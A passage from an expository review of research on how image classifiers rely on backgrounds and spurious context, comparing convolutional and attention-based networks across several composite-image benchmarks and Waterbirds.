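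Pinto and colleagues also ran a more artificial test of whether attention discourages shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, for example a 0 to every car and a 1 to every truck, and fine-tuned the networks to tell the two combinations apart. Either the digit or the photograph would have been enough. Nearly every network, whether convolutional or transformer, relied on the digit and made almost no use of the photograph. Shuffling the digits cut accuracy to about 48%, no better than guessing, while shuffling the photographs left it above 99%. ViT-L/16 was the only partial exception, with accuracies of 53% and 96%.

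### The same reaction can mean different things

*DECAF* (Lei You, August 2026) used ImageNet-9's background swaps to audit 24 ready-made ImageNet-1k classifiers, including wide ResNets and ViTs, and 48 networks trained on ImageNet-9 itself. Its purpose was to interpret how a classifier reacts to a new background, not to rank architectures.

The method starts with two composites of the same object, one with a same-class background and one with a random-class background. It blurs both into the same picture, then sharpens that picture in stages back into each composite. At nine points, it compares the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class in each version.

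Suppose the classifier ends up 0.30 less confident on the random-class background. Stages where it was already less confident on that background count as *evidence*, and stages where it was more confident count as *contradiction*. If the final difference is below 0.02, all the differences along the way count as *fragility*. The three parts add up to the total reaction.

Cases with almost the same total reaction often differed in behaviour. Lei You matched 8,289 pairs of cases whose totals differed by at most 5%, and checked their behaviour separately, for example by testing whether the new background changed the classifier's answer. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of the three parts matched a behaviour that was present. The total alone did so in 35.0%, about the same as picking one of the three at random.

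Ranking models by total reaction was also unreliable. When the pictures appeared patch by patch instead of all at once, the total grew by about 80%, mostly because contradiction and fragility increased. The rankings from the two presentations had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.86 when models were ranked by evidence alone.

The background gap avoids this problem because it compares only the finished pictures. The plain before-and-after difference worked best for finding pictures on which a new background does real damage, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.93 for evidence. But it missed classifiers that seemed unaffected by one swap and then changed their answers when the picture was blurred, pixelated or otherwise disturbed. Fragility identified these with an AUC of 0.88. An unchanged answer after a single swap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

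### Letting half the classifiers choose the backgrounds

Random backgrounds mix harmless changes with harmful ones. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for the worst backgrounds instead, and took care that the networks being compared had no part in choosing them. (ImageNet-OOC1k takes another route and varies how closely the background is related to the object.)

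The objects and backgrounds come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. Li used eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight kinds of background (sky, trees, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). Li cut out 100 objects of each kind and cropped 100 backgrounds of each kind, all from different photographs. Each background consisted almost entirely of one material and contained no labelled object. Li scaled the objects to the same length and pasted each one once onto the centre of every kind of background, which gave 100 pictures for each of the 64 combinations.

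A *pairing* gives each kind of object its own background, for example trucks on sea and cats on grass, with no background used twice. There are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 pairings. All of them use the same cut-outs and the same crops, so a difference in accuracy between two pairings can only come from which object is on which background.

Li took 40 ImageNet classifiers, each from a different family of architectures, from timm, a public library of trained image models. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li sorted them by accuracy, paired neighbors in that order, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went into a selection half and which into an evaluation half.

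The 20 classifiers in the selection half chose the pairing. For each object *f* and background *b*, Li computed

effect(*f*, *b*) = accuracy on *f* over *b* − accuracy on *f* over plain grey

averaged over those 20 classifiers. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest sum of its eight effects. It can't give every object its own worst background. Cars do worst on a concrete wall, for example, where they lose 21 points compared with grey, but the wall goes to the buses, and the cars get clouds.

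Scoring is more lenient than in the peafowl test. A classifier's score for "dog" is the total probability it gives to all 118 of ImageNet's dog classes, and its answer is whichever of the eight objects has the highest total. A building in the background therefore can't cause an error just by having its own class, as the plate of pasta might have in the lobster pictures.

Some kinds of object match ImageNet's classes better than others, though. Horse, train and airplane correspond to one class each, and the horse class, "sorrel", covers only one colour of horse. This may partly explain why average accuracy is only about 50% even on random pairings, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

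### Pasting objects back where they came from

A classifier might misclassify composites because of the pasting rather than the background. Li compares one set of composites with another, so much of this effect should cancel. As a check, Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph, with the same blending as in the other composites and one extra crop and resize. Li excluded a classifier from the main result if its number of correct answers on these 800 pictures differed from its number on the originals by more than eight.

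Of the 20 held-out classifiers, 18 passed on the photographs used to choose the pairing, and 14 passed on a new set. Wide ResNet-50-2 failed on both. On the new photographs, pasting an object back made 6 of the model's correct answers wrong but corrected 21 of its errors. Four of the six classifiers that failed on the new set did better after the pasting, so composites are not always harder to classify than photographs.

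The check only limits the net change, so a classifier could pass with ten answers spoiled and ten corrected. It also can't cover every effect of pasting, since the edge of a truck stands out more against the sea than against its own street. Li therefore softened the edges in one repeat and trimmed them by a pixel in another. Neither changed the results by more than about 0.3 points.

### From 50.3% to 43.7%

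On the photographs used to choose the hardest pairing, the 18 classifiers that passed averaged 42.4% accuracy with that pairing, compared with 49.8% over random pairings. This 7.4-point drop shows that the pairing was hard even for classifiers that were not used to choose it. But the drop may exaggerate the difficulty, because the hardest of 40,320 pairings is probably hard partly through chance effects such as a few awkward cut-outs. After allowing for the search over pairings, Li could be confident only that the true drop was above 1.3 points, which is below the 3-point minimum set beforehand for a drop to count.

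So Li sampled 1,600 new photographs and kept the pairing. This time accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7% for the 14 classifiers that passed, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. On a third set of 1,600 photographs, accuracy fell 7.1 points for all 20 held-out classifiers.

The selection half lost 6.6 points on the new photographs too. Choosing the backgrounds therefore put those classifiers at no visible disadvantage in this test, though one might fear such a disadvantage for the CLIP probe or for the convolutional networks that helped to select Spurious ImageNet. Li also repeated the coin flips 200 times, and the half that did not choose the backgrounds always lost between 5.8 and 7.6 points on the new photographs.

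Li let the selection half choose individual pictures by matching each cut-out with the crop that made the whole set hardest. On those pictures, held-out classifiers lost 11.8 points, far more than with the hardest pairing. When Li applied the same matches by position to new photographs, the drop was only 2.8 points, so much of the difficulty had come from the particular pictures. A benchmark that keeps only pictures that fool some models can therefore make the kinds of context it contains look much harder than they are.

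The full search may not have been necessary. On the new photographs, the hardest of 200 random pairings was only 1.2 points easier than the hardest pairing from the full search, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Airplanes in front of buildings

Two combinations account for about 70% of the drop. The table gives the effect of each background in the selection half and the drop for the 14 held-out classifiers on the new photographs, both in percentage points. The last column shows how often COCO's training photographs of the object also contain some of that background.

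| Object | Background | Effect compared with grey | Drop compared with random pairings | Found together in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | building | −51.3 | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck | sea | −21.4 | 13.9 | 2% |
| Bus | concrete wall | −16.0 | 6.9 | 19% |
| Cat | grass | −23.9 | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse | snow | −10.7 | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog | sky | −0.4 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train | trees | −3.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
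| Car | clouds | −12.1 | −1.8 | 16% |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea were also the hardest pairings in all 200 alternative splits of the classifiers. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowers the held-out classifiers' scores on the new photographs by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6, so there is probably still a small effect. The 6.6-point average therefore describes these eight objects more than backgrounds in general. Li's margins of error account for using different photographs but not different objects.

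Classifiers recognise airplanes best on plain grey. Compared with grey, airplanes lose only 4 to 6 points on sky or clouds, but 27 to 51 on every other background. Since grey contains no sky, the harm must come from something the buildings or grass add, such as clutter or evidence for another object, rather than from the missing sky. Rarity doesn't explain the pattern either, because airplanes often appear near buildings, at least in COCO, and still lose far more there than horses lose in snow, where they seldom appear.

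Building backgrounds raise accuracy on trains by 1.3 points over grey ones, which would fit with buildings counting as evidence for trains. If most of the misclassified airplanes were labelled as trains, the building would be spurious context and "train" the induced class. Li reports only whether the answers were right, so this remains a guess.

### The better classifiers lose less

In the peafowl and dog tests, the ranking of networks could change greatly from one scenario to the other. Li found no such large change between the hardest pairing and the average of all 64 combinations. On the new photographs, one classifier reliably outperformed the other over all combinations in 79 of the 91 possible pairs of classifiers. None of these leads reliably reversed on the hardest pairing.

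The criterion was strict, because the former leader had to fall behind by more than 2 points even after allowing for sampling error. One pair of models came fairly close to meeting it, with ReXNet-R 2.0x leading FocalNet-B by 2.1 points over all combinations but trailing it by 3.8 on the hardest pairing. Still, accuracy on the hardest pairing followed ImageNet accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.93 after a standard rescaling. Averaging over eight combinations probably evens out some of the quirks that a single scenario like the peafowl exposes.

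Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy had smaller drops. The rank correlation between accuracy and drop size was −0.91 on the first set of photographs and −0.80 on the new one. VGG-16, an old convolutional network with an ImageNet accuracy of 73.4%, lost 11.5 points on the new set. MaxxViT-V2 Base, a hybrid of convolution and attention with an accuracy of 86.6%, lost 2.4 points. One would expect this pattern if general accuracy explained the differences between models.

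The relationship makes it harder to compare training data. Of the 20 held-out classifiers, 15 trained on ImageNet-1k alone and five used additional data. This table shows their average drops in percentage points. The averages include the classifiers that failed the pasting check, and the drops are relative to the average of all 64 combinations.

| Training data | First photographs | New photographs | Third set |
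|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only (15 classifiers) | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Further data (5 classifiers) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The five classifiers trained on additional data lose less accuracy on all three sets, and would probably do so on other photographs too. But they are also much more accurate on ImageNet, averaging 86.0% against 77.8% for the other 15, so one would expect a smaller drop whatever their training data.

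By a rough estimate, extra data brought no benefit beyond what the classifiers' accuracy would predict. Among the 15 ImageNet-1k-only classifiers, a straight line fitted to the drops on the new photographs falls by about 0.46 points for every extra point of ImageNet accuracy. At 86.0% accuracy, the line predicts a drop of 3.8 points. The five classifiers with further data lose 4.9 points on average, with both figures measured against random pairings. The estimate is rough because the line has to extend past the most accurate of the 15, at 83.8%.

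ReXNet-R 2.0x is the only one of the five whose accuracy falls within the range of the other 15. It was pre-trained on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet, gets 82.6% on ImageNet, and loses 7.7 points. The four classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1k that score between 81.5% and 83.8% lose 6.0, 5.4, 3.2 and 1.8 points.

Pre-training may still have helped indirectly, by making the five classifiers so accurate, which could explain their smaller drop. It could also have helped directly, if more varied pictures weakened particular associations. The comparison can't separate these two effects. Separating them requires networks that differ only in their pre-training, which is easier to arrange with small tasks such as Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land and water.

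### Attention among classifiers of equal accuracy

Li doesn't compare architectures. Seven of the 20 held-out classifiers use attention, most of them together with convolutions, so the groups are too small for a reliable average. Since accuracy matters so much, it makes more sense to compare classifiers that are nearly equal on ImageNet. There are five such pairs, each with one network that uses attention and one convolutional network that doesn't. The drops are for the new photographs, compared with random pairings.

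| ImageNet accuracy | With attention | Drop | Without attention | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.5 and 76.6 | LeViT-128S | 9.9 | DenseNet-121 Blur | 9.9 |
| 78.4 and 78.7 | CaiT-XXS24 | 7.7 | FBNetV3-D | 6.6 |
| 82.0 and 81.5 | CoAtNeXt Nano | 5.4 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 6.0 |
| 82.6 and 82.6 | XCiT-S24 | 3.2 | ReXNet-R 2.0x | 7.7 |
| 85.8 and 86.2 | CAFormer-S36 | 5.4 | PP-HGNetV2-B6 | 4.5 |

The networks with attention lose 6.3 points on average, and those without it lose 6.9. If the XCiT pair is excluded, the networks with attention lose more on average. The margin of error on a single drop is about ±3.5 points, and four of the ten networks failed the pasting check. Even so, an advantage of several points for attention would probably have appeared in more than one or two of the pairs. FocalNet-B, which replaces attention with another way of gathering information from across the picture,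 has the smallest of the 20 drops, at 1.8 points.

Two of the 40 classifiers are very large transformers with web-scale pre-training. EVA Giant has the highest ImageNet accuracy, 88.9%, but ranks fifth of 14 on the new photographs, with 53.8% over all combinations. It loses 4.6 points on the hardest pairing. The convolutional PP-HGNetV2-B6 loses about as much on that pairing and scores 59.4% over all combinations.

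BEiT-3 Large, from the selection half, loses only 0.4 points, the least of the 40 models. ConvNeXt-XL, a convolutional network pre-trained on the larger ImageNet and with similar ImageNet accuracy, loses 2.8. BEiT-3's pre-training data included COCO, however, so it may have trained on the photographs from which Li cut the objects. The gap may therefore not show an advantage of large pretrained transformers.

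## Objects on less and less related backgrounds

Li's hardest pairing lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on new photographs, but it involved only eight kinds of background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on backgrounds ranging from closely related to almost unrelated, and measured how accuracy changed as the backgrounds became less related. They call this set of composite images ImageNet-OOC1k.

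To make the backgrounds, they erased the main object from 1,137 ImageNet validation photographs, filled the hole with an image-editing model and checked each result by eye. They also cut out 12,321 objects belonging to 918 classes. For the main test, they pasted up to four objects of every class at random positions on each of 260 backgrounds, which gave 953,862 composites. On average, the objects were a little under half the width and half the height of the picture.

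### A distance made from classifier weights

The distance is between the class of the pasted object and the class of the object erased from the background. If the erased object was a jacamar, a tropical bird, another bird should be close to it and a television far away.

Like the CLIP probe in the peafowl test, an ordinary ImageNet classifier has one weight vector per class in its last layer. Similar classes tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For classes *i* and *j*, Bersch and colleagues start from the cosine dissimilarity of the vectors:

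dissimilarity(*i*, *j*) = 1 − (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) / (length of *w*ᵢ × length of *w*ⱼ)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a dot product of 0 and a dissimilarity of 1.

The team computed this for every pair of classes in ten classifiers, five ViTs and five convolutional networks. The values vary more in some classifiers than in others, so the team subtracted each classifier's average and divided by its standard deviation before averaging across the ten. They then rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1 and, for each background, ranked the classes from nearest to furthest.

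Accuracy should fall as this distance grows. Suppose all the weight vectors have length 1, and the background adds a pattern to the picture's features that exactly matches *w*ⱼ, the vector of the erased class. This adds *w*ⱼ · *w*ⱼ = 1 to the score of the erased class and *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ to the score of the pasted object's class. The difference, 1 − *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ, is the distance. Real features won't fit this example exactly, but the distance should roughly track how strongly a background favours the erased class over the pasted one.

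Background distance doesn't measure whether an object belongs in a scene. Canoes and beavers look nothing alike, so a river with a canoe erased from it would probably count as a distant background for a beaver.

### The same decline in 35 models

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 ready-made models, including ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs, BEiTs and CLIP. All of them became less accurate as the distance between object and background grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the nearest 25 ranks and the furthest 25, and the drop for individual models ranged from 9 to 19 points.

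Some of this drop comes from the objects. Classes that are far from most backgrounds may also have cut-outs that are hard to recognise on any background. A regression that adjusted for the difficulty of each cut-out and each background reduced the average drop to 9.9 points. This is the better estimate of the background's effect, and all 35 models still showed a drop. The position of the object and the sharpness of its pasted edges made almost no difference.

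The decline is also an average over backgrounds. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance in the five models used for this check. The strongest declines were mostly on nature scenes, while rises were more common on scenes with people, rooms or roads. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them. Their definition of distance could also contribute, since a dog and a lamp are very different classes but both fit in a living room. Neither explanation has been tested yet.

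### Is the distance circular?

The distance was defined using weights from eight of the 35 models, which might have made the test unusually hard for those eight, but they showed no clear disadvantage. Under the averaged distance, they lost 15.4 points, compared with 17.2 for the six other ResNets and EfficientNets and 13.3 for the other 21 models, which came from other families.

The team also ranked the composites by one classifier's weights at a time. The table compares each model's drop under its own weights with its average drop under other models' weights, in percentage points.

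| Model | Own weights | Other models' weights |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 384-pixel images | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.3 | 10.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 13.6 | 14.2 |

Only ResNet-101 does much worse under its own weights, but those weights also produce an average drop of 20.5 points in the other 34 models.

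As a further check, Bersch and colleagues used three transformers that were not among the original ten and had learned their features without labels. They trained a linear probe on each and computed distances from its weights. The drops were 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points.

Other measures of relatedness gave different results. When the team measured how similar two classes' photographs look, using the features of one of those three transformers, accuracy fell and then recovered, ending about 2 points above where it started. Distances in WordNet also gave a U-shaped curve, as did CLIP's embeddings of the class names for most models. The steady decline therefore appears only when relatedness is measured with weights trained to tell ImageNet's classes apart, as the dot-product argument would suggest. It supports the claim that classifiers do worse when the background favours a class whose weights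 differ more from the object's, but not the broader claim that accuracy falls as backgrounds become less related.

### Comparing the designs

The last column of the table is the fairest for comparing architectures, because no model's own weights affect its result. The three convolutional networks fall in the middle, with ViTs on both sides. ViT-L/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 but loses slightly more accuracy. The number of patches seems to matter more, since ViT-B/32 cuts the picture into 49 patches instead of ViT-B/16's 196 and loses about 5 points more.

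The paper plots the curves for ConvNeXt, BEiT and CLIP but doesn't list each model's drop. All three families are among the 21 models that lose 13.3 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the six ResNets and EfficientNets, which are all convolutional. This gap may suggest that older convolutional designs suffer more, though the group of 21 also includes six ConvNeXts and two older convolutional networks, and the comparison does not adjust for general accuracy or pre-training data.

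Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. For six representative models (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, a DeiT, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and CLIP), putting the object on a black, white or random-noise background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph. Some of that loss may come from cutting out the object rather than from the missing context.

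With only the background left, the same six models named the erased object in 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. By Neuhaus and colleagues' standard, these correct answers count as errors because the context alone triggered the label. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the erased object's class, nine times as many as expected by chance. Others, such as "seashore", described what was left in the picture.

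Across all 35 models, the erased class was among the top five answers in up to about 40% of pictures. The rates were highest for BEiT and ConvNeXt and lower for CLIP and the older convolutional networks. Attention doesn't explain the difference, since BEiT uses it and ConvNeXt doesn't. A high rate also doesn't mean that a model will be misled more often, because a network that uses background information well may also recognize objects well.

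### Patches that name the object

When a network misclassifies a composite, it may never have recognised the object, or it may have recognised it but still based its answer on the background. Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16 to distinguish these cases, using 75,000 of the composites.

In ViT-B/16, the 196 patch vectors have the same length as the class token, so the final weights that turn the class token into class scores can do the same for any patch vector. This technique, the *logit lens*, can be used after every layer to find each patch's top-scoring class. The team counts a patch as favouring the object if that class is clearly closer to the object's class than to the background's.

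They sorted the pictures into four outcomes:

- A *clean win* is a correct answer where at least 20 patches name the exact object and more than 75% of the patches that favour either side favour the object.
- A *contested win* is any other correct answer.
- *Found but lost* is a wrong answer where at least 20 patches still name the exact object.
- *No detection* is a wrong answer where fewer than 20 do.

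In clean wins, the number of patches labeled as the object grows to about 142 by the end. An average cut-out covers only about 10% of the background, or some 20 patches, so most of those 142 patches show little or none of the object and are labeled as it because attention has spread the information across the picture. The number reaches only about 54 in found-but-lost cases and 3 or 4 in no-detection cases.

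In the found-but-lost cases, the class token and the patches both move towards the object's class up to the second-last layer. In the last layer, the patches keep moving towards it, but the class token moves away. The closeness of the class token's top answer to the object's class falls from about 48% to 23%, on a scale where 100% is the object's own class. Part of this fall is inevitable, because the category includes only pictures on which the class token ended up wrong. Still, the right class is among the class token's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and typically comes second.

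The team repeated the analysis on four other transformers. ViT-RelPos-B/16 averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. The last column shows the gain from the correction rule described below.

| Model | Correct | Found but lost | No detection | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 48.0% | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 28.7% | 5.7 points |
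| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 1.1 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 1.9 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% | 1.9 points |

No detection is the most common error in all five. In ViT-B/16, it also accounts for most of the extra errors on more distant backgrounds, while found-but-lost cases become only modestly more common. A distant background therefore usually leaves hardly any patches classified as the object by the end, and the class token's late change explains a smaller part of the decline.

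The class token probably doesn't cause the found-but-lost cases, since they are just as common in the model that averages its patches. Something similar could happen in a ResNet, which also averages, but nobody has run this analysis on a convolutional network.

### Swapping first and second place

If the right answer often comes second, a simple rule might recover it. Bersch and colleagues swap the top two answers when the patches classified as the second class form a tighter cluster than those classified as the first, the two scores are close, and the two classes are far apart in the distance described above. The last condition prevents swaps between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

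On ViT-B/16, the rule corrected the answers for 4,277 found-but-lost pictures and 428 others, but made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 4,249 pictures out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. A looser rule gained 6.5 points but made 1,574 correct answers wrong.

The team chose the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the 5.7-point gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pictures. With the same thresholds, the other four transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In ViT-S/16, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it corrected found-but-lost ones, and accuracy rose only because the rule happened to fix other errors. The rule may also work especially well on composites, since each contains one object pasted in one place. The gain shows that the patches contained usable evidence for the object, but not why the network failed to use it.

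### Removing one patch at a time

Reading the patches shows which classes they would name, but not whether the final answer depends on them. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, test this directly on ordinary photographs. They delete one patch, run the network again and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. After doing this for all 196 patches, they compare the patches inside the box that annotators drew around the object with those outside it:

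maximum index = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

If deleting the most important patch inside the box lowers the probability by 0.10, and deleting the most important patch outside it lowers the probability by 0.20, the index is 2. An index above 1 means the answer may depend on context. A second index uses the average influence of the patches inside and outside the box instead of the largest.

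A transformer can process 195 patches as easily as 196, so a removed patch doesn't have to be replaced. A convolutional network needs a complete image, and filling the hole with grey or black can itself cause errors. The method therefore works well for comparing transformers with one another, but can't be used to compare them with convolutional networks.

An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (2025), compares three versions of ViT-B/16. One learned from labels in the usual way. The other two first learned from pictures without labels, one with DINO, which trains a network to match another network's output, and one by filling in hidden patches. On 26,317 photographs that all three classify correctly, the maximum index averages 0.64 for the ordinary version, 0.35 for the DINO version and 0.68 for the version that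 fills in patches. All three have the same architecture, so the large difference must come from the training. But learning without labels doesn't reliably help, since the DINO version has the lowest index and the version that fills in patches has the highest.

DINO's advantage nearly disappears on photographs that at least one of the three models gets wrong (0.83, against 0.94 and 0.84). The earlier version also counts a patch as influential if deleting it *raises* the probability of the right answer, so some of the influence outside the box may come from patches that made that answer less likely.

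The classes with the highest indices include "puck", at 3.84 in the ordinary version, which is consistent with a convolutional network's trouble with that class in Spurious ImageNet. "Space bar" is even higher, at 4.99, but the patches outside its box probably show the rest of the keyboard, which is hardly misleading. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures reliance on anything outside the box, and that the boxes are sometimes wrong or too small.

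Deleting single patches should work best for small, concentrated cues, such as the watermarks the team found. It could easily miss a lawn, because dozens of grass patches remain after one is deleted. The method also needs 196 extra runs per picture and a box for every object. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) propose an unsupervised alternative in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*.

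### Small objects on the wrong background

For the ordinary ViT-B/16, the maximum index is 0.88 for the smallest objects and 0.51 for the largest, so the background seems to matter more when the object is small. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied object size. They cut the rectangle around each object out of ImageNet photographs, filled the hole, and shrank the rectangle to 56, 84 or 112 pixels a side. They then pasted it onto a 224-pixel background, either the original or a random one, in the centre or in the top right corner. At 56 pixels, the rectangle covers a sixteenth of the picture, compared with an average of about half for object boxes in ImageNet.

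The collection is called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy for centred objects, first on their own background and then on a random one. CoAtNet combines convolution with attention, and Hiera and MViTv2 are transformers that work in stages of decreasing resolution. Only ConvNeXt and the ViT were pre-trained on additional data.

| Network | ImageNet-1k | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
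|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 85.9 | 59.6 → 20.2 | 74.4 → 50.8 | 79.8 → 67.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 45.8 → 11.8 | 62.2 → 23.4 | 72.4 → 55.9 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6 | 40.8 → 5.3 | 66.6 → 25.9 | 72.7 → 45.5 |
| Hiera-Base | 84.5 | 49.5 → 4.6 | 67.6 → 21.8 | 74.1 → 47.3 |
| MViTv2-Small | 83.8 | 41.4 → 5.4 | 67.4 → 29.5 | 70.5 → 48.0 |
| ViT-Base, pre-trained with CLIP | 81.9 | 44.8 → 7.2 | 63.7 → 28.6 | 71.3 → 46.4 |

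Object size matters even when the background is right: ConvNeXt-Base loses 20 points when objects shrink from 112 to 56 pixels on their own backgrounds. This strengthens the earlier worry about the bird's size in the peafowl test.

At 112 pixels, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points for ConvNeXt, 17 for ResNet-50, and 22 to 27 for the four networks with attention. For most of the networks, the drop is larger at 84 pixels than at 56, but only because so little accuracy is left at 56. At that size, ConvNeXt keeps about a third of its correct answers and Hiera less than a tenth. Moving the small objects to the corner lowers accuracy further for all the networks, to little more than 1% for Hiera and MViTv2.

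These drops mix two effects, because a random background both removes helpful context and adds misleading context. Fatima and colleagues didn't include a plain grey background, which would have separated the two effects. When an object covers only a sixteenth of the picture, a label that matches something in the background can also be reasonable.

The ResNet-50's advantage on random backgrounds seems to come from its training rather than from convolution. Fatima and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and other heavy augmentation. It is as accurate on ImageNet as the one in the table, at 80.3%, but gets only 45.1% on random backgrounds at 112 pixels, which is 10.7 points lower and slightly below the CLIP-trained ViT. The gap between these two versions of one architecture is about as large as the gap between the table's ResNet-50 and the transformers.

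Heavy augmentation didn't reliably help either. The augmented ResNet-50 did better than a plainly trained one (76.1% on ImageNet) on random backgrounds with small centred objects, but worse with objects in the corner at all three sizes. At 112 pixels in the corner, the augmented model scored 36.4% and the plain one 46.6%. In the peafowl test, by contrast, newer recipes had helped in all 24 pairs.

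ConvNeXt's lead could come from its pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but the CLIP-trained ViT learned from 400 million captioned images and has no such lead. Fatima and colleagues attribute the lead to ConvNeXt's data augmentation instead, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with their own ResNet-50 results.

A harder version of the test uses backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base often recognised even with the object erased, such as "gondola" and "volleyball". The objects come from ten classes, nine of them dog breeds. With centred objects at 112 pixels, accuracy falls from 83.2% to 45.4% for ConvNeXt, from 79.4% to 35.6% for ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 16.0% for Hiera. ConvNeXt does best here even though it was the model used to choose the background classes. With the object in the corner, however, its accuracy is only 17.0%, against 28.6% for ResNet-50.

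The team also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 from the table on equal numbers of composites for every size, position and kind of background. For centred objects, the drop from own to random backgrounds shrank from 34.0 points to 7.7 at 56 pixels, and from 16.6 to less than 2 at 112. Exposure to pasted objects isn't enough to explain this, because fine-tuning only on larger objects with their own backgrounds gave the worst results on the hard pictures. The test and training composites came from the same process, so the gain may not carry over to firefighters or bird feeders. Still, changing the training pictures removed most of the drop without any change to the architecture.

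## Tests that vary the pre-training data

In most of the comparisons so far, the pre-trained networks were also larger, more accurate or trained with a different recipe. A few experiments come closer to changing only the pre-training. They start the same architecture from two different sets of weights and then give both versions the same task.

### Landbirds and waterbirds

The best-known task of this kind is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built in 2020 by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. A classifier has to choose between two labels, "landbird" and "waterbird". The 4,795 training pictures fall into four very unequal groups:

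| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right, missing only the 240 with unusual pairings. Because average accuracy can be high even when a classifier does badly on one group, researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of its accuracies on the four groups.

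Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned each of twelve architectures on Waterbirds twice, once from ImageNet-1k weights and once from ImageNet-21k weights. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with the ImageNet-1k result first.

| Network | Design | Average | Worst group | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-S | transformer | 90.6 → 93.6 | 65.1 → 76.2 | 11.1 |
| DeiT3-M | transformer | 93.2 → 94.2 | 69.8 → 80.8 | 11.0 |
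| DeiT3-B | transformer | 91.6 → 95.7 | 69.6 → 82.5 | 12.9 |
| Swin-T | hybrid transformer | 91.3 → 93.9 | 50.7 → 78.5 | 27.8 |
| Swin-S | hybrid transformer | 93.1 → 94.8 | 62.5 → 83.2 | 20.7 |
| Swin-B | hybrid transformer | 92.3 → 95.7 | 61.7 → 87.5 | 25.8 |
| BiT R50x1 | convolutional | 86.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 75.1 | 11.6 |
| BiT R101x1 | convolutional | 87.3 → 94.1 | 64.9 → 77.5 | 12.6 |
| BiT R50x3 | convolutional | 87.0 → 94.9 | 60.3 → 80.5 | 20.2 |
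| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 85.1 → 90.3 | 63.2 → 69.6 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 86.4 → 92.5 | 67.6 → 74.2 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 87.3 → 93.1 | 66.1 → 76.7 | 10.6 |

All twelve models are more accurate on the worst group when pre-trained on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, than on ImageNet-1k, with an average gain of 14.8 percentage points. The transformers' average worst-group accuracy is slightly lower than the convolutional networks' with ImageNet-1k weights (63.2% against 64.3%) but higher with ImageNet-21k weights (81.5% against 75.6%).

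The transformers' larger average gain is weak evidence that transformers in general make better use of extra data, because most of it comes from Swin, which improves by 25 points on average. BiT improves by 15, DeiT3 by 12 and ConvNeXt by 8, so BiT, a convolutional family, gains more than DeiT3, a transformer family. ConvNeXt's low averages are also odd, since it had smaller background gaps than Swin on ImageNet-9. Unsuitable fine-tuning settings could explain them, as Ghosal and colleagues describe separate settings for transformers and for BiT but none for ConvNeXt.

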